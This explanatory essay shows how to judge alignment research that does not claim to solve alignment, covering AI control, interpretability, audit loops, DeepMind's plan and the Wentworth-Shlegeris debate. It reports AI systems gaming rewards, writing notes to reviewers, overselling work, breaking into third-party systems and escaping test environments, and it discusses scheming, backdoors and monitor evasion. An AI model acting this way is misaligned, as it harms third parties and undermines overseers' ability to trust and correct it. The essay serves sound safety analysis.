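# How to judge AI alignment research that does not claim to solve alignment

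## What a partial alignment agenda is

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues something else, as when a system that should give correct answers learns to give answers that merely look correct. Alignment is difficult because of how developers build modern AI. They give a simple, flexible learning algorithm a vast amount of data and adjust billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve, so nobody writes out the rules a large language model uses to answer a question. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of such models, compared the process to evolution in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast on AI risk. Both processes produce intricate, capable things, and nothing in either process favors things that people can understand.

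Developers commonly steer a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes several ways this can go wrong. One is that when raters can't check whether a model's statements are true, their approval no longer depends on whether they are. Good conduct in training may also fail to carry over to situations that the training never covered. A model that learned to be honest only in circumstances like those of its training would have the same training record as one that learned to be honest in general.

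The most feared case is scheming, in which an AI deliberately works against its overseers while appearing to cooperate, for instance by behaving well until its developers have deployed it and can no longer easily correct it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rohin Shah, who heads alignment and safety research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that no argument had convinced him that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though he finds it plausible enough to work on. Misconduct on a smaller scale has already occurred. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

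Much of the debate concerns two stages of AI development. Early transformative AI means the first systems, at roughly human level, that can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that supervision gets harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens. A method that works at the earlier stage may therefore be useless at the later one. According to Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the researchers he criticizes plan to make early transformative AI trustworthy enough to do much of the work of aligning superintelligence, so that people need not work out how to do it by themselves.

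### From one solution to several safeguards

Alignment researchers have often spoken of *the* solution to the alignment problem. Dung and Mai call this the "unitary model", in which safety is expected to come from a single, extremely reliable technique. Anyone who holds this view will judge research by whether it could become that technique. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven researchers, openly applies this standard. Its author looked for work that addressed the core difficulties and came with a plan for solving them within five years, and found very little.

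Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, once inspired a similar hope. Nanda said in his interview that he had thought researchers might come to understand everything important in a neural network. They could then rule out deception, because too little would remain unexplained to conceal it. He still thinks the attempt was worth making, but the networks turned out to be too messy, and he no longer sees a realistic way to get such strong guarantees.

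The alternative is defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Safety engineers often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes and an accident happens only if the holes line up. Dung and Mai call each hole a failure mode, a condition under which a safeguard has a real chance of not working. They prefer this model for two main reasons. First, a catastrophe would do so much harm that the chance of one has to be extremely small, and they doubt that any single technique can make it small enough. Second, the techniques available so far have a poor record. In an experiment published in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built a backdoor into a language model that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. The backdoor could survive training on human feedback, training on examples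 of good conduct and adversarial training, even in combination.

That experiment is good evidence against relying on any one of the three methods. It also shows that using all three may not be much safer than using one, since here they failed together. Adding a method helps only to the extent that it fails under different conditions from the others.

An imperfect method that counts as a failed solution under the unitary model may be a useful component under the layered model, though the components together may still not be enough. Google DeepMind's plan is an example. Shah and colleagues want to train models to have the intended goals, monitor them and restrict their access in case the training fails, and use interpretability to strengthen both the training and these safeguards. They would also use AI to harden society against misuse, for example by quickly patching weaknesses in critical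 infrastructure. They call the plan "a roadmap rather than a solution" because many of its research problems remain open.

### Partial by their proponents' own account

A partial agenda is a research program whose proponents say that it lowers risk but would not by itself make advanced AI safe. The definition depends on what the proponents claim. Objecting that a partial agenda will not solve alignment therefore repeats what they have already conceded, though it would be a serious objection to someone who promised a solution.

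AI control is a clear example of a partial agenda. It is research on keeping outcomes acceptable even if the AI in use is misaligned and tries to subvert the safeguards around it. Buck Shlegeris, one of its main proponents, answered Wentworth's critique by writing that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". He called it a tractable way to make the situation safer and said it deserves a substantial fraction of all safety research. People dispute whether it deserves that much, but both men agree that it is incomplete.

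Nanda takes a comparable view of his own field. He told 80,000 Hours that he does not expect interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a neural network is not deceiving its users, just as no one could guarantee that a given person will never betray a friend. He used to see a low chance that interpretability is "an incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance that it is a medium one, and he does not want the field to shrink. In December 2025 he, Lewis Smith and other colleagues set out the new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, with less reverse-engineering of whole networks and more work on specific problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from advanced AI.

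A partial agenda needs a theory of change, the chain of causes by which the work is supposed to reduce risk. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalog of research agendas, gives one for pragmatic interpretability: researchers apply their skills to concrete problems, this quickly yields tools for monitoring and control, and the tools help detect problems such as hidden goals in real systems. Any of these steps can fail. Nanda stresses, for instance, that a monitor has to be cheap, and gives the example of one that doubles the cost of running Google's Gemini models. A laboratory might well decline to use such a monitor, however accurate it was.

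Other groups have moved the same way. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team at Google DeepMind used to favor conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence and avoided work on aligning current products. The team now does a good deal of that work, because it thinks current models probably resemble the ones that will first accelerate AI research. Lindsey describes a related change at Anthropic, from a long-term program of fully understanding neural networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some researchers see this shift as giving up on the real problem. The teams' candor does not settle that argument, because a team can be open about its modest aims and still put its effort in the wrong place.

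### Four ways of being partial

"Partial" covers at least four different shortcomings, and a judgment that suits one of them can be wrong for another.

Some agendas address only certain threats. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse, where a person directs an AI to do harm, and on misalignment. They leave out structural risks, their term for risks that arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. Even if their whole plan worked, other work would have to address those risks.

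Other work applies only up to some level of capability. Proponents of AI control argue that laboratories can meet its standard for early transformative AI without a fundamental breakthrough, but they do not claim this for superintelligence. Shlegeris thinks the techniques probably also help with "moderately superintelligent" models, though he concedes that the phrase is vague. Shah and colleagues accept a similar limit in their plan because they expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them, so developers can prepare for the next few steps and postpone the rest. That reasoning would fail if capabilities made a large enough jump.

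Lowering a probability is also different from bounding it. Bounding a risk means showing that it is below a stated level, and many useful methods cannot do this. Shah and Farquhar describe tests that place a model in situations from real deployment where it has an opportunity for sabotage. They guess that these tests are unlikely to catch a very competent schemer but may catch an early, clumsier one. If a model fails such a test, its developers have important evidence, but if it passes, they have only some reassurance and still no figure for the remaining risk.

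Finally, some agendas give researchers more time to do other safety work. Language models usually write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary words, before they answer a hard question, and overseers can read it for signs of bad intent. Nobody expects this to last forever. Shah and Farquhar count helping companies keep the reasoning readable for longer than they otherwise would have as a major achievement of their team, since researchers can meanwhile study more powerful systems, investigate incidents and build better monitors. The period may be short, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The value of this kind of work always depends on what other people do with the extra time.

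One agenda can be partial in several of these ways. Control research concentrates on scheming and applies mainly to early transformative AI, and its proponents say it would "substantially reduce" the danger but not remove it. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs to know how it is incomplete, because a second monitor for scheming would not cover other threats or make the methods work on more capable models. Other threats need their own safeguards. The capability limit requires a way to notice when a new model is near it and a decision about what to do then.

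### Choosing research and deciding to proceed

People who say that an agenda "reduces risk" may be answering either of two questions. Researchers and funders ask which work should get additional effort. A laboratory about to train or release a system asks whether its safeguards are enough to go ahead.

Choosing research means comparing the marginal contribution of each option, which is the difference one more unit of money or work makes, given what others will do anyway. Deciding whether to proceed with a system depends instead on a threshold, sufficiency, which is met when the safeguards in place make the remaining risk acceptable. Suppose a planned system carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and a funder can choose among three projects that cost the same and would lower that chance by 0.5, 1 or 3 percentage points. The funder should choose the third, but ranking the projects doesn't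 show whether the remaining 7 percent risk is acceptable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly observes that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough.

A technique can also be a poor target for extra funding but still matter to the case that a model is safe. Dung and Mai note that training on human feedback is commercially valuable and that developers now use it by default. A charitable funder would probably add little by paying for more of it, but a laboratory could hardly explain why its model is safe without mentioning it. Dung and Mai draw two conclusions from the finding that many alignment techniques share failure modes. The first is that current risk is higher than it seems, which is a reason for caution in developing and deploying AI. The second is that research should often favor techniques that fail under different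 conditions from the others, even if those techniques are individually less reliable. Such a technique could be well worth funding even if it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

Shlegeris's defense of control is an answer of the first kind. Wentworth's case does not convince him that control should get less than, say, 20 percent of safety research effort. Someone could accept that share and still think that no laboratory should deploy a system whose safety depends on control.

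To justify going ahead, a laboratory needs something closer to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues list control as one possible basis for such a case, in which the laboratory would argue that it would notice harmful outputs and act in time to prevent the harm. Research needs a good chance of helping to be a worthwhile investment. To support a safety case, the same research has to work on the particular system in question, at that system's level of capability.

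A favorable decision about one system also does not cover the next. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a LessWrong post that reproduces his 2026 interview, Shah rejects the goal "Know how to align ASI (artificial superintelligence), or else do nothing" and describes planning over periods of three months to five years. He sees the task as finding out whether each next step of scaling is safe. He thought at the time that the next step was safe, but allowed that at some point a step might not be. A laboratory that works this way can proceed with partial safeguards as long as they suffice for the next step, but it needs to be able to recognize when they don't and stop there.

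## Writing down what the agenda claims and what it depends on

The first step in judging an agenda is to turn "this research helps", which is compatible with almost any result, into a claim that some observation could refute. The claim should name the threat, the range of AI capability the work applies to, who has to adopt it, by when and at what cost, and the risk that would remain if all went well. If the proponents have left any of this out, an evaluator can fill it in and ask whether they accept the wording.

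The table does this for an invented agenda that monitors AI agents writing code inside a laboratory.

| Field | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Misaligned AI | Agents that secretly put flaws into the laboratory's safety code |
| Capability | Advanced AI | Agents that must write out their reasoning to plan such an attack |
| Adopter | The industry | The security team of each laboratory that runs such agents |
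| Deadline | Soon | Before agents can change that code without human review |
| Cost | Affordable | At most 5 percent on top of the cost of running the agents |
| Risk left | Less than now | One attempt in five, and every attempt by an agent that can plan silently |

Evidence can count against the claim in the right-hand column, which would be false if testers playing a misaligned agent got half their attempts past the monitor. The deadline is an event rather than a date because the monitor has to be ready when the agents get their new permissions.

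Laboratories sometimes publish claims in roughly this form. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026, for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. By January 1, 2027, the company would have an internal method for testing the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, at least as good as all the participants in its public reward program combined. It planned to test this with a report comparing the two sets of findings, and gave its confidence as moderate. It declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of rewarded attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. Outsiders can dispute that comparison because they know what Anthropic promised. But the goal does not include a cost, and outperforming outsiders at finding jailbreaks does not show how far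 the risk of an attack has fallen.

### A worked example: Putting up Bumpers

Whole agendas are harder to describe precisely than single goals, but *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, gives enough detail to fill in most of the fields. The title compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The threat is that a developer unknowingly puts a misaligned system in a position to do severe harm, for example by sabotaging safety research delegated to it. The claim covers systems at about the level of human experts, and the safeguards have to be in place before such systems do alignment research by themselves, which Bowman thought could be a couple of years away.

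He states four premises about how hard the problem is:

- Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned system.
- Existing training methods can probably align early systems well enough, at least under ideal circumstances.
- Researchers are unlikely to learn soon how to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed.
- If an early system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this before the harm occurs.

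He derives a loop from these. Developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points they audit it with many methods in parallel, including interpretability and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. When an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it, and try again. Once the warning signs stop, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

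Some problems are easy to fix. In a 2025 thread, Bowman described one that had persisted through fairly substantial safety training. A colleague then noticed that the team had left out a set of training data it had prepared, at least partly because of a typo in a configuration file. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a harder case. In February 2026, the company saw its Claude Mythos Preview model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

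Bowman's central hypothesis is that the loop will converge after a reasonably small number of rounds, so that developers no longer see warning signs, and that a model that gets this far will very likely be aligned "in the relevant sense". If the loop doesn't converge, the developers know they have a problem and can learn something about it from the failures. But if it converges on a misaligned model, they release that model with more confidence than they would have had without the audits. The claim that passing models are aligned therefore needs the hardest testing.

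Bowman acknowledges that the approach largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". He expects the understanding behind it to resemble today's machine learning engineering more than aerospace engineering. He defends the choice by arguing that a deeper science of alignment is unlikely to arrive in time.

### Does a model that passes deserve trust?

How much to trust a model that passes its audits depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of training attempts succeed, and that the audits pass 95 percent of aligned models and 5 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 760 aligned models and 10 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passed would have an almost 99 percent chance of being aligned. If only 5 percent of attempts succeeded, half the models that passed the same audits would be misaligned.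 Each model that fails the audits is some evidence that training rarely succeeds, so a model that passes on the twentieth attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on the first, even if the audits are equally accurate both times.

The audits may also become less reliable. Developers who retrain a model because of what an audit found can remove the warning sign without fixing its cause. Over many rounds, they may select a model that is good at passing audits. If this raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 5 to 50 percent, about 12 percent of the passing models would be misaligned instead of 1 percent, even if 80 percent of attempts produced an aligned model. Rewarding a model directly for satisfying a detector makes the danger worse. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping monitors out of the training signal because the model could learn to hide the bad behavior.

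Bowman raises the selection problem too. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all his proposed audits could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without making the audits much less reliable, while a developer with only two or three could be unlucky within a handful of rounds. He recommends introducing new checks late if there are many rounds. He also wants researchers who know every audit to try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeeded, that would show the audits were inadequate, but if they failed, that would be only indirect evidence of safety, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

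Anthropic has since deliberately trained a large model, known as Hacker-Opus, on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems. Yet *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus from models in ordinary use. This is strong evidence against trusting a model because it passes the standard tests, but weaker evidence against Bowman's full set, which also includes checks inside the model and after release.

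Real incidents provide similar evidence. Anthropic examined four cases from its cybersecurity testing in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, a habit of interpreting evidence so as to justify carrying on. This is a problem for a loop that requires developers to diagnose a fault before they retrain.

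The incidents show that Bowman's premise about detection needs a time limit. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026 and Anthropic discovered it in August, which would be far too late for some kinds of harm. The incidents do not refute the premise, because it concerns unrecoverable harm, and Anthropic found that the models had stuck to their assigned exercises and had not tried to conceal what they did.

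Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the conditions. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has now added tests for these behaviors to its pre-release checks. Good scores on those tests will mean less as developers adjust training in response to them. Anthropic's newest models also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a held-out test, which is better evidence of real improvement.

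The loop also takes time. Bowman writes that each round could mean discarding much of an expensive training run, and that the plan only works if competitors and regulators give developers enough time. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the company to have less than a month's lead over its rivals when it most needs one. If that is right, pausing all of the company's development for about a month would use up the lead.

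### Google DeepMind's plan and its eight conditions

The plan that Shah and colleagues published for Google DeepMind in April 2025 covers more threats than Bowman's and states its scope with similar care. It is meant for systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. The team thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it favored methods that developers can quickly add to current training. It also acknowledged that protection against misuse achieves little unless every leading developer has it, because an attacker can switch to the least protected system.

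The plan pairs each of its background assumptions with a consequence for the research. For instance, because AI may come to exceed human ability, the team uses AI to help human overseers. A reader who doubts an assumption can therefore see which part of the plan depends on it.

Michael Dickens, a writer on AI safety, looked for further assumptions. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls Google's plan the best from any leading AI company that he knows of, and then lists eight conditions on which he thinks it depends:

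1. Capabilities improve fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research can itself be aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
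6. Google devotes enough computing power to alignment research when more profitable uses are available.
7. An AI capable enough to solve alignment does not already threaten human survival.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

Dickens argues that the plan fails if any one of these eight conditions is false, so it can be likely to fail even if each condition is likely to hold. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all eight hold, each would need to be almost 99 percent likely.

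The 43 percent figure assumes that Dickens's conditions are independent. If each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold can range from 20 percent, if no two ever fail at once, to 90 percent, if they always fail together. Some of the conditions clearly go together. For example, time to prepare safeguards is more likely when capabilities don't jump, so treating those two as independent makes the estimate too low. The figure is useful mainly as a warning that a list of plausible steps may not be a plausible plan.

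It also assumes that one failure destroys all the benefit. Suppose the plan would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if every condition held. If any failure reduced the benefit to nothing, the expected reduction would be 4.3 points. If each failed condition instead took away an eighth of the benefit, the expected reduction would be 9 points, more than twice as much, with the same probabilities.

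To find out which case applies, an evaluator can suppose that one condition is false and ask what the other parts of the plan still do. If tests miss a dangerous capability, developers never switch on the safeguards that require a positive test, but limits on what every agent may access still work. If no AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment, Google loses a route to aligning superintelligence, but monitoring can still stop sabotage by Google's existing systems. Shah and colleagues describe automated research as a way to speed up alignment work, not as the primary aim, so less of their plan depends on the last four conditions than Dickens implies.

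How much one failure matters also depends on what the evaluator wants from the plan. Dickens asks for a path to sufficiency that ends in aligned superintelligence, and a gap anywhere in such a path can make the whole plan fail. For a funder interested in the marginal contribution of better monitoring, only the few conditions under which monitoring helps need to hold.

### Plans whose parts survive each other's failure

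Dickens calls a plan "depth-first" when each step relies on the one before. He wants AI companies to publish "breadth-first" plans as well, in which one action works if condition A is true, another works if B is true even if A is false, and a third works if C is true even if A and B are both false. Such a plan fails only if all three conditions are false. If each condition independently has a 60 percent chance of being true, a plan that needs all three works about 22 percent of the time, and a plan that needs at least one works about 94 percent of the time.

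The comparison holds only if each action would be enough by itself. Three safeguards that each remove a tenth of the risk aren't a complete plan, even if they depend on different conditions. A common cause of failure would lower the 94 percent. Breadth also costs money, since a developer has to fund work that it hopes never to need. Dickens thinks a few top-level alternatives capture most of the value, because branches of branches cover increasingly unlikely situations. He credits Google with some breadth because its plan includes AI control as a second line of defense.

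Another obvious branch would cover what to do if the assumption that capabilities will not jump turns out to be false. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, accepts planning mostly for gradual progress but objects to having no real plan for a sudden leap. He asks for a smaller plan that settles in advance who may sound the alarm, when they must do it and what happens next, because there will be little time and strong pressure to carry on.

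Dickens drafted his essay soon after Google's plan came out and finished it a year later, and he warns that he may have missed changes. The main document is still current, and in July 2026 Shah and Farquhar called it the best place to read their team's overall vision. They have since added that they expect to rely more on AI control if models stop reasoning in readable text, the kind of fallback Dickens wanted. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) ties the strength of those controls to how well a model can evade detection and how much harm it could do.

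Anthropic has changed its practice more visibly than its premises. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family of models to have its alignment assessed during training, as Bowman's loop requires. After the break-ins, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection in its cybersecurity tests, and it added monitors that can block an action before it happens. It also called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which would help provide the time Bowman's plan needs. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, between April and July 2026. An evaluator has to compare the texts to find out whether the company has reconsidered the hypothesis behind the loop, because a new version number does not show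 this.

### Signs of a badly stated claim

The easiest problem to spot is a claim that names no threat. "Makes models safer" could mean fewer insults or less sabotage, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other. Naming threats properly takes work. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes a report on a single model, Claude Opus 4, that took six months of analysis and used information from hundreds of people. The report identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. A small research group can't do that for every project, but it can describe one pathway and say where its work would interrupt that pathway.

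Technical research often shows that a method works but leaves open who would use it. The evaluator should ask which particular team could adopt the method and what that team would have to give up. If the benefit requires every leading developer to take part, the agenda also depends on persuading them, and that condition should be listed with the technical ones.

The scope of a claim may also widen under criticism. Suppose the proponents of a monitor claim it works on early transformative AI, and a critic objects that superintelligence is the greater danger. If they reply that the monitored systems will go on to align superintelligence, they have made a new claim. This claim depends on several of Dickens's conditions, including enough computing power for alignment research and an AI that can solve the problem before it becomes too dangerous to use. Tests of the monitor provide no evidence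 for either. Scope can also shrink, as it would if a defender of Bowman's loop decided after an incident that the model had been aligned "in the relevant sense" all along. Researchers can guard against both changes by writing down the scope, and an example of a result that would count as failure, before the results come in.

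## Estimating how much risk the agenda removes

Once a claim is precise, an evaluator can estimate how far one more team or grant would lower the chance of catastrophe. This marginal contribution is a product of five numbers:

marginal contribution = P(threat) × fraction removed × P(adopted) × P(not done anyway) × P(surviving later)

P(threat) is the chance that the threat would cause a catastrophe without the extra work. The fraction removed is the share of that chance the work would eliminate if developers used it. P(not done anyway) is the chance that nobody else would produce the same result in time. The last number is the chance that humanity survives the more capable systems that follow if it escapes this threat.

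Each probability should be conditional on the earlier conditions being true. P(adopted), for example, is the chance of adoption if the threat is real. A laboratory that has just caught its own AI attempting sabotage will spend more on a monitor than one that has seen nothing wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder could pay for one more team to work on the hypothetical agenda for monitoring AI agents that write a laboratory's code. The table gives a best guess and a plausible range for each input, and the result when only that input moves to the end of its range. The numbers are illustrative.

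| Input | Best guess | Range | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(threat) | 10% | 5–20% | 0.038–0.15 |
| Fraction removed | 10% | 5–15% | 0.038–0.11 |
| P(adopted) | 50% | 30–70% | 0.045–0.105 |
| P(not done anyway) | 30% | 10–60% | 0.025–0.15 |
| P(surviving later) | 50% | 1–90% | 0.0015–0.135 |

The best guesses multiply to 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300 of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

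Because the estimate is a product, the input that affects it most is the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. Here that is the chance of surviving the later risk from superintelligence, which changes the result by a factor of 90. Adoption changes it by a factor of a little over 2, so a month spent interviewing security teams about the monitor would improve the estimate less than a better view of superintelligence would. An evaluator who already has a firm view of the later risk should look next at what other people are likely to do anyway, which changes the result by a factor of 6.

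P(threat) is easier to estimate, and to revise, when the evaluator splits it by cause. In early 2024 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put probabilities on three ways in which training could produce catastrophic misalignment:

- 5–10 percent that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, would do it alone.
- 10–15 percent that later reinforcement learning would select a misaligned persona, one of the many characters a pretrained model can imitate.
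- 20–25 percent that a great deal of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, would produce agents that seek resources and power.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5 percent, because models trained only to predict text had remained predictors as they grew. The midpoint of P(threat) for that cause fell from 7.5 to 3 percent, so a project aimed only at pretraining would have lost 60 percent of its estimated value even though the project itself had not changed. Training on long tasks still worried him most, because developers had done little of it and so had little evidence about its danger.

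The formula counts only the harm that the work prevents directly, but work on an early threat may also change the chance of surviving later, for instance by giving researchers more time with a useful AI. An evaluator should estimate that effect separately and add it. Much in the dispute over AI control depends on the size of this effect.

### Wentworth's case against control research

John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that most of the total risk comes from sources other than scheming by early transformative AI. He considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible range for the chance that an early system schemes successfully. But early transformative AI is much weaker than superintelligence, so he thinks it is unlikely to be what kills people. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves some hard technical problems.

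His alternative is a story about "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. A laboratory builds an early transformative AI and asks it how to align superintelligence. The AI gives a plausible answer that doesn't work. The laboratory's alignment team misses the mistake because nobody can safely test the answer on a superintelligence and the team has only worked on weaker systems. The laboratory thinks it has a solution, so it lets the AI improve itself and discovers the mistake too late. The AI never deceives anyone on purpose, so a perfect defense against scheming would not change the outcome.

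Wentworth adds several variants. Managers may never ask the alignment team for a solution, or a large organization may implement a simplified version that fails. A sycophantic AI may supply clever arguments for whatever the team already believes. The team may ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get a reassuring answer with a subtle, lethal gap. Someone may inspect the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and the laboratory may then rely on its research even though the research is wrong.

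One reader objected that an AI able to make surprising, testable discoveries in physics would have shown it could produce more than slop. Wentworth replied that the same AI could still produce slop about alignment. Training reinforces whatever evaluators approve of. Where results are hard to check, evaluators make predictable mistakes, and an answer that exploits those mistakes can score higher than a correct one. If he is right, an AI's record in mathematics or programming is weak evidence of whether to trust its alignment research.

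Some evidence of slop in current systems comes from Redwood Research, the organization behind much of the work on control. Its *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AIs that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on harder and larger tasks. This is one researcher's experience, and it concerns faults that a person could notice, while Wentworth's story requires faults that a whole team of experts would miss. Still, such misreporting is a good reason not to rely on these AIs for work that people can't check.

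Wentworth also considers whether control research might teach lessons that carry over to superintelligence. He notes that control researchers mostly don't expect this, and he doubts that their methods would keep working after even modest changes in AI. If developers reached human-level AI by making the written reasoning thousands of times longer, that reasoning might resemble the records of a whole simulated society more than one person's thoughts. Nobody could read more than a tiny part of it, and summarizing it accurately would itself be a research problem. Some members of that society would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was aligned. He compares the system to a charity whose staff talk constantly about reducing poverty while the charity's effects are quite different.

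He doesn't think that adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence fixes the problem with control. Each generation of AI would have to help align the next, so every generation would have to do sound research, and slop at any stage could break the chain.

### Shlegeris's reply and the debate they did not have

In his comment on Wentworth's essay, Shlegeris said he would not want control to fall below about 20 percent of safety research because he thinks that preventing early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research is "quite robustly good for reducing AI risk". He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who would ignore the threat. He had not published a detailed estimate of its importance, partly because it depends on complicated forecasts, such as whether escaped AIs might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise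 have avoided.

Shlegeris also defines control more broadly than Wentworth does. He includes getting useful research out of AIs that are scheming, though he admitted that the field had mostly studied how to stop them from causing sudden catastrophes. He would like people to work on getting good research out of AIs that aren't scheming, but he doesn't count that as control. Most of the slop Wentworth describes comes from AIs that aren't scheming, so control doesn't address it even under Shlegeris's broader definition.

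About eight months later Wentworth wrote, "We've identified a crux, and that's the state of things." A crux is a point on which the rest of a disagreement depends. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and he thinks Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither had argued that point in depth. In terms of the formula, they first disagreed about the importance of later survival, and ended up disagreeing about P(threat) and whether developers would solve the problem anyway.

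Elsewhere in the comments, Shlegeris said that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming. Wentworth replied that the AIs would probably not scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main issue. If both stayed at their current levels, he said, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to aligning superintelligence. He argued that scheming might not be the bottleneck because the critical systems may arrive before there are huge numbers of genius-level AIs, scheming AIs may fail to cooperate with each other, or basic measures such as reading the chain of thought may still work well enough. The last reason is weaker than it was in early 2025, since models have become better at reasoning silently.

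They also disagreed about a technique for catching an AI's lies. Shlegeris imagined asking an AI a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out, having it justify its answer, then asking the question again in different words. He thought even a brilliant liar would struggle to give consistent reasons for the same wrong answer. Wentworth objected that a typical lie would not be an arbitrary number. The AI could deliberately make a natural mistake, or repeat a wrong view that most experts hold, and give the same answer both times. Researchers could test this by choosing questions where experts tend to make the same error, training a model to give the experts' answer even though it can work out the correct one, and counting how often Shlegeris's method catches the lie. The result would help an evaluator estimate the fraction of risk removed.

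As it stands, Wentworth's argument is a good reason not to make control most of safety research. It doesn't show that the next team should work on something else, because a small share of the risk may take little work to remove. Shlegeris's reply, by contrast, doesn't establish how much effort control should get. "Robustly good" means that the benefit is very likely above zero, which is compatible with giving control 20 percent of the field's effort or 2 percent.

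### The two-stage model in numbers

Another reader of Wentworth's essay liked the two-stage model but wanted numbers in it, and supplied hypothetical ones. In this example, the early stage carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the later stage a 99 percent risk. Spending a billion dollars on control would lower the early risk to 5 percent, while spending it on alignment would lower the later risk to 98 percent. Humanity has to survive both stages, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

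| Extra spending | Survives early stage | Survives later stage | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |

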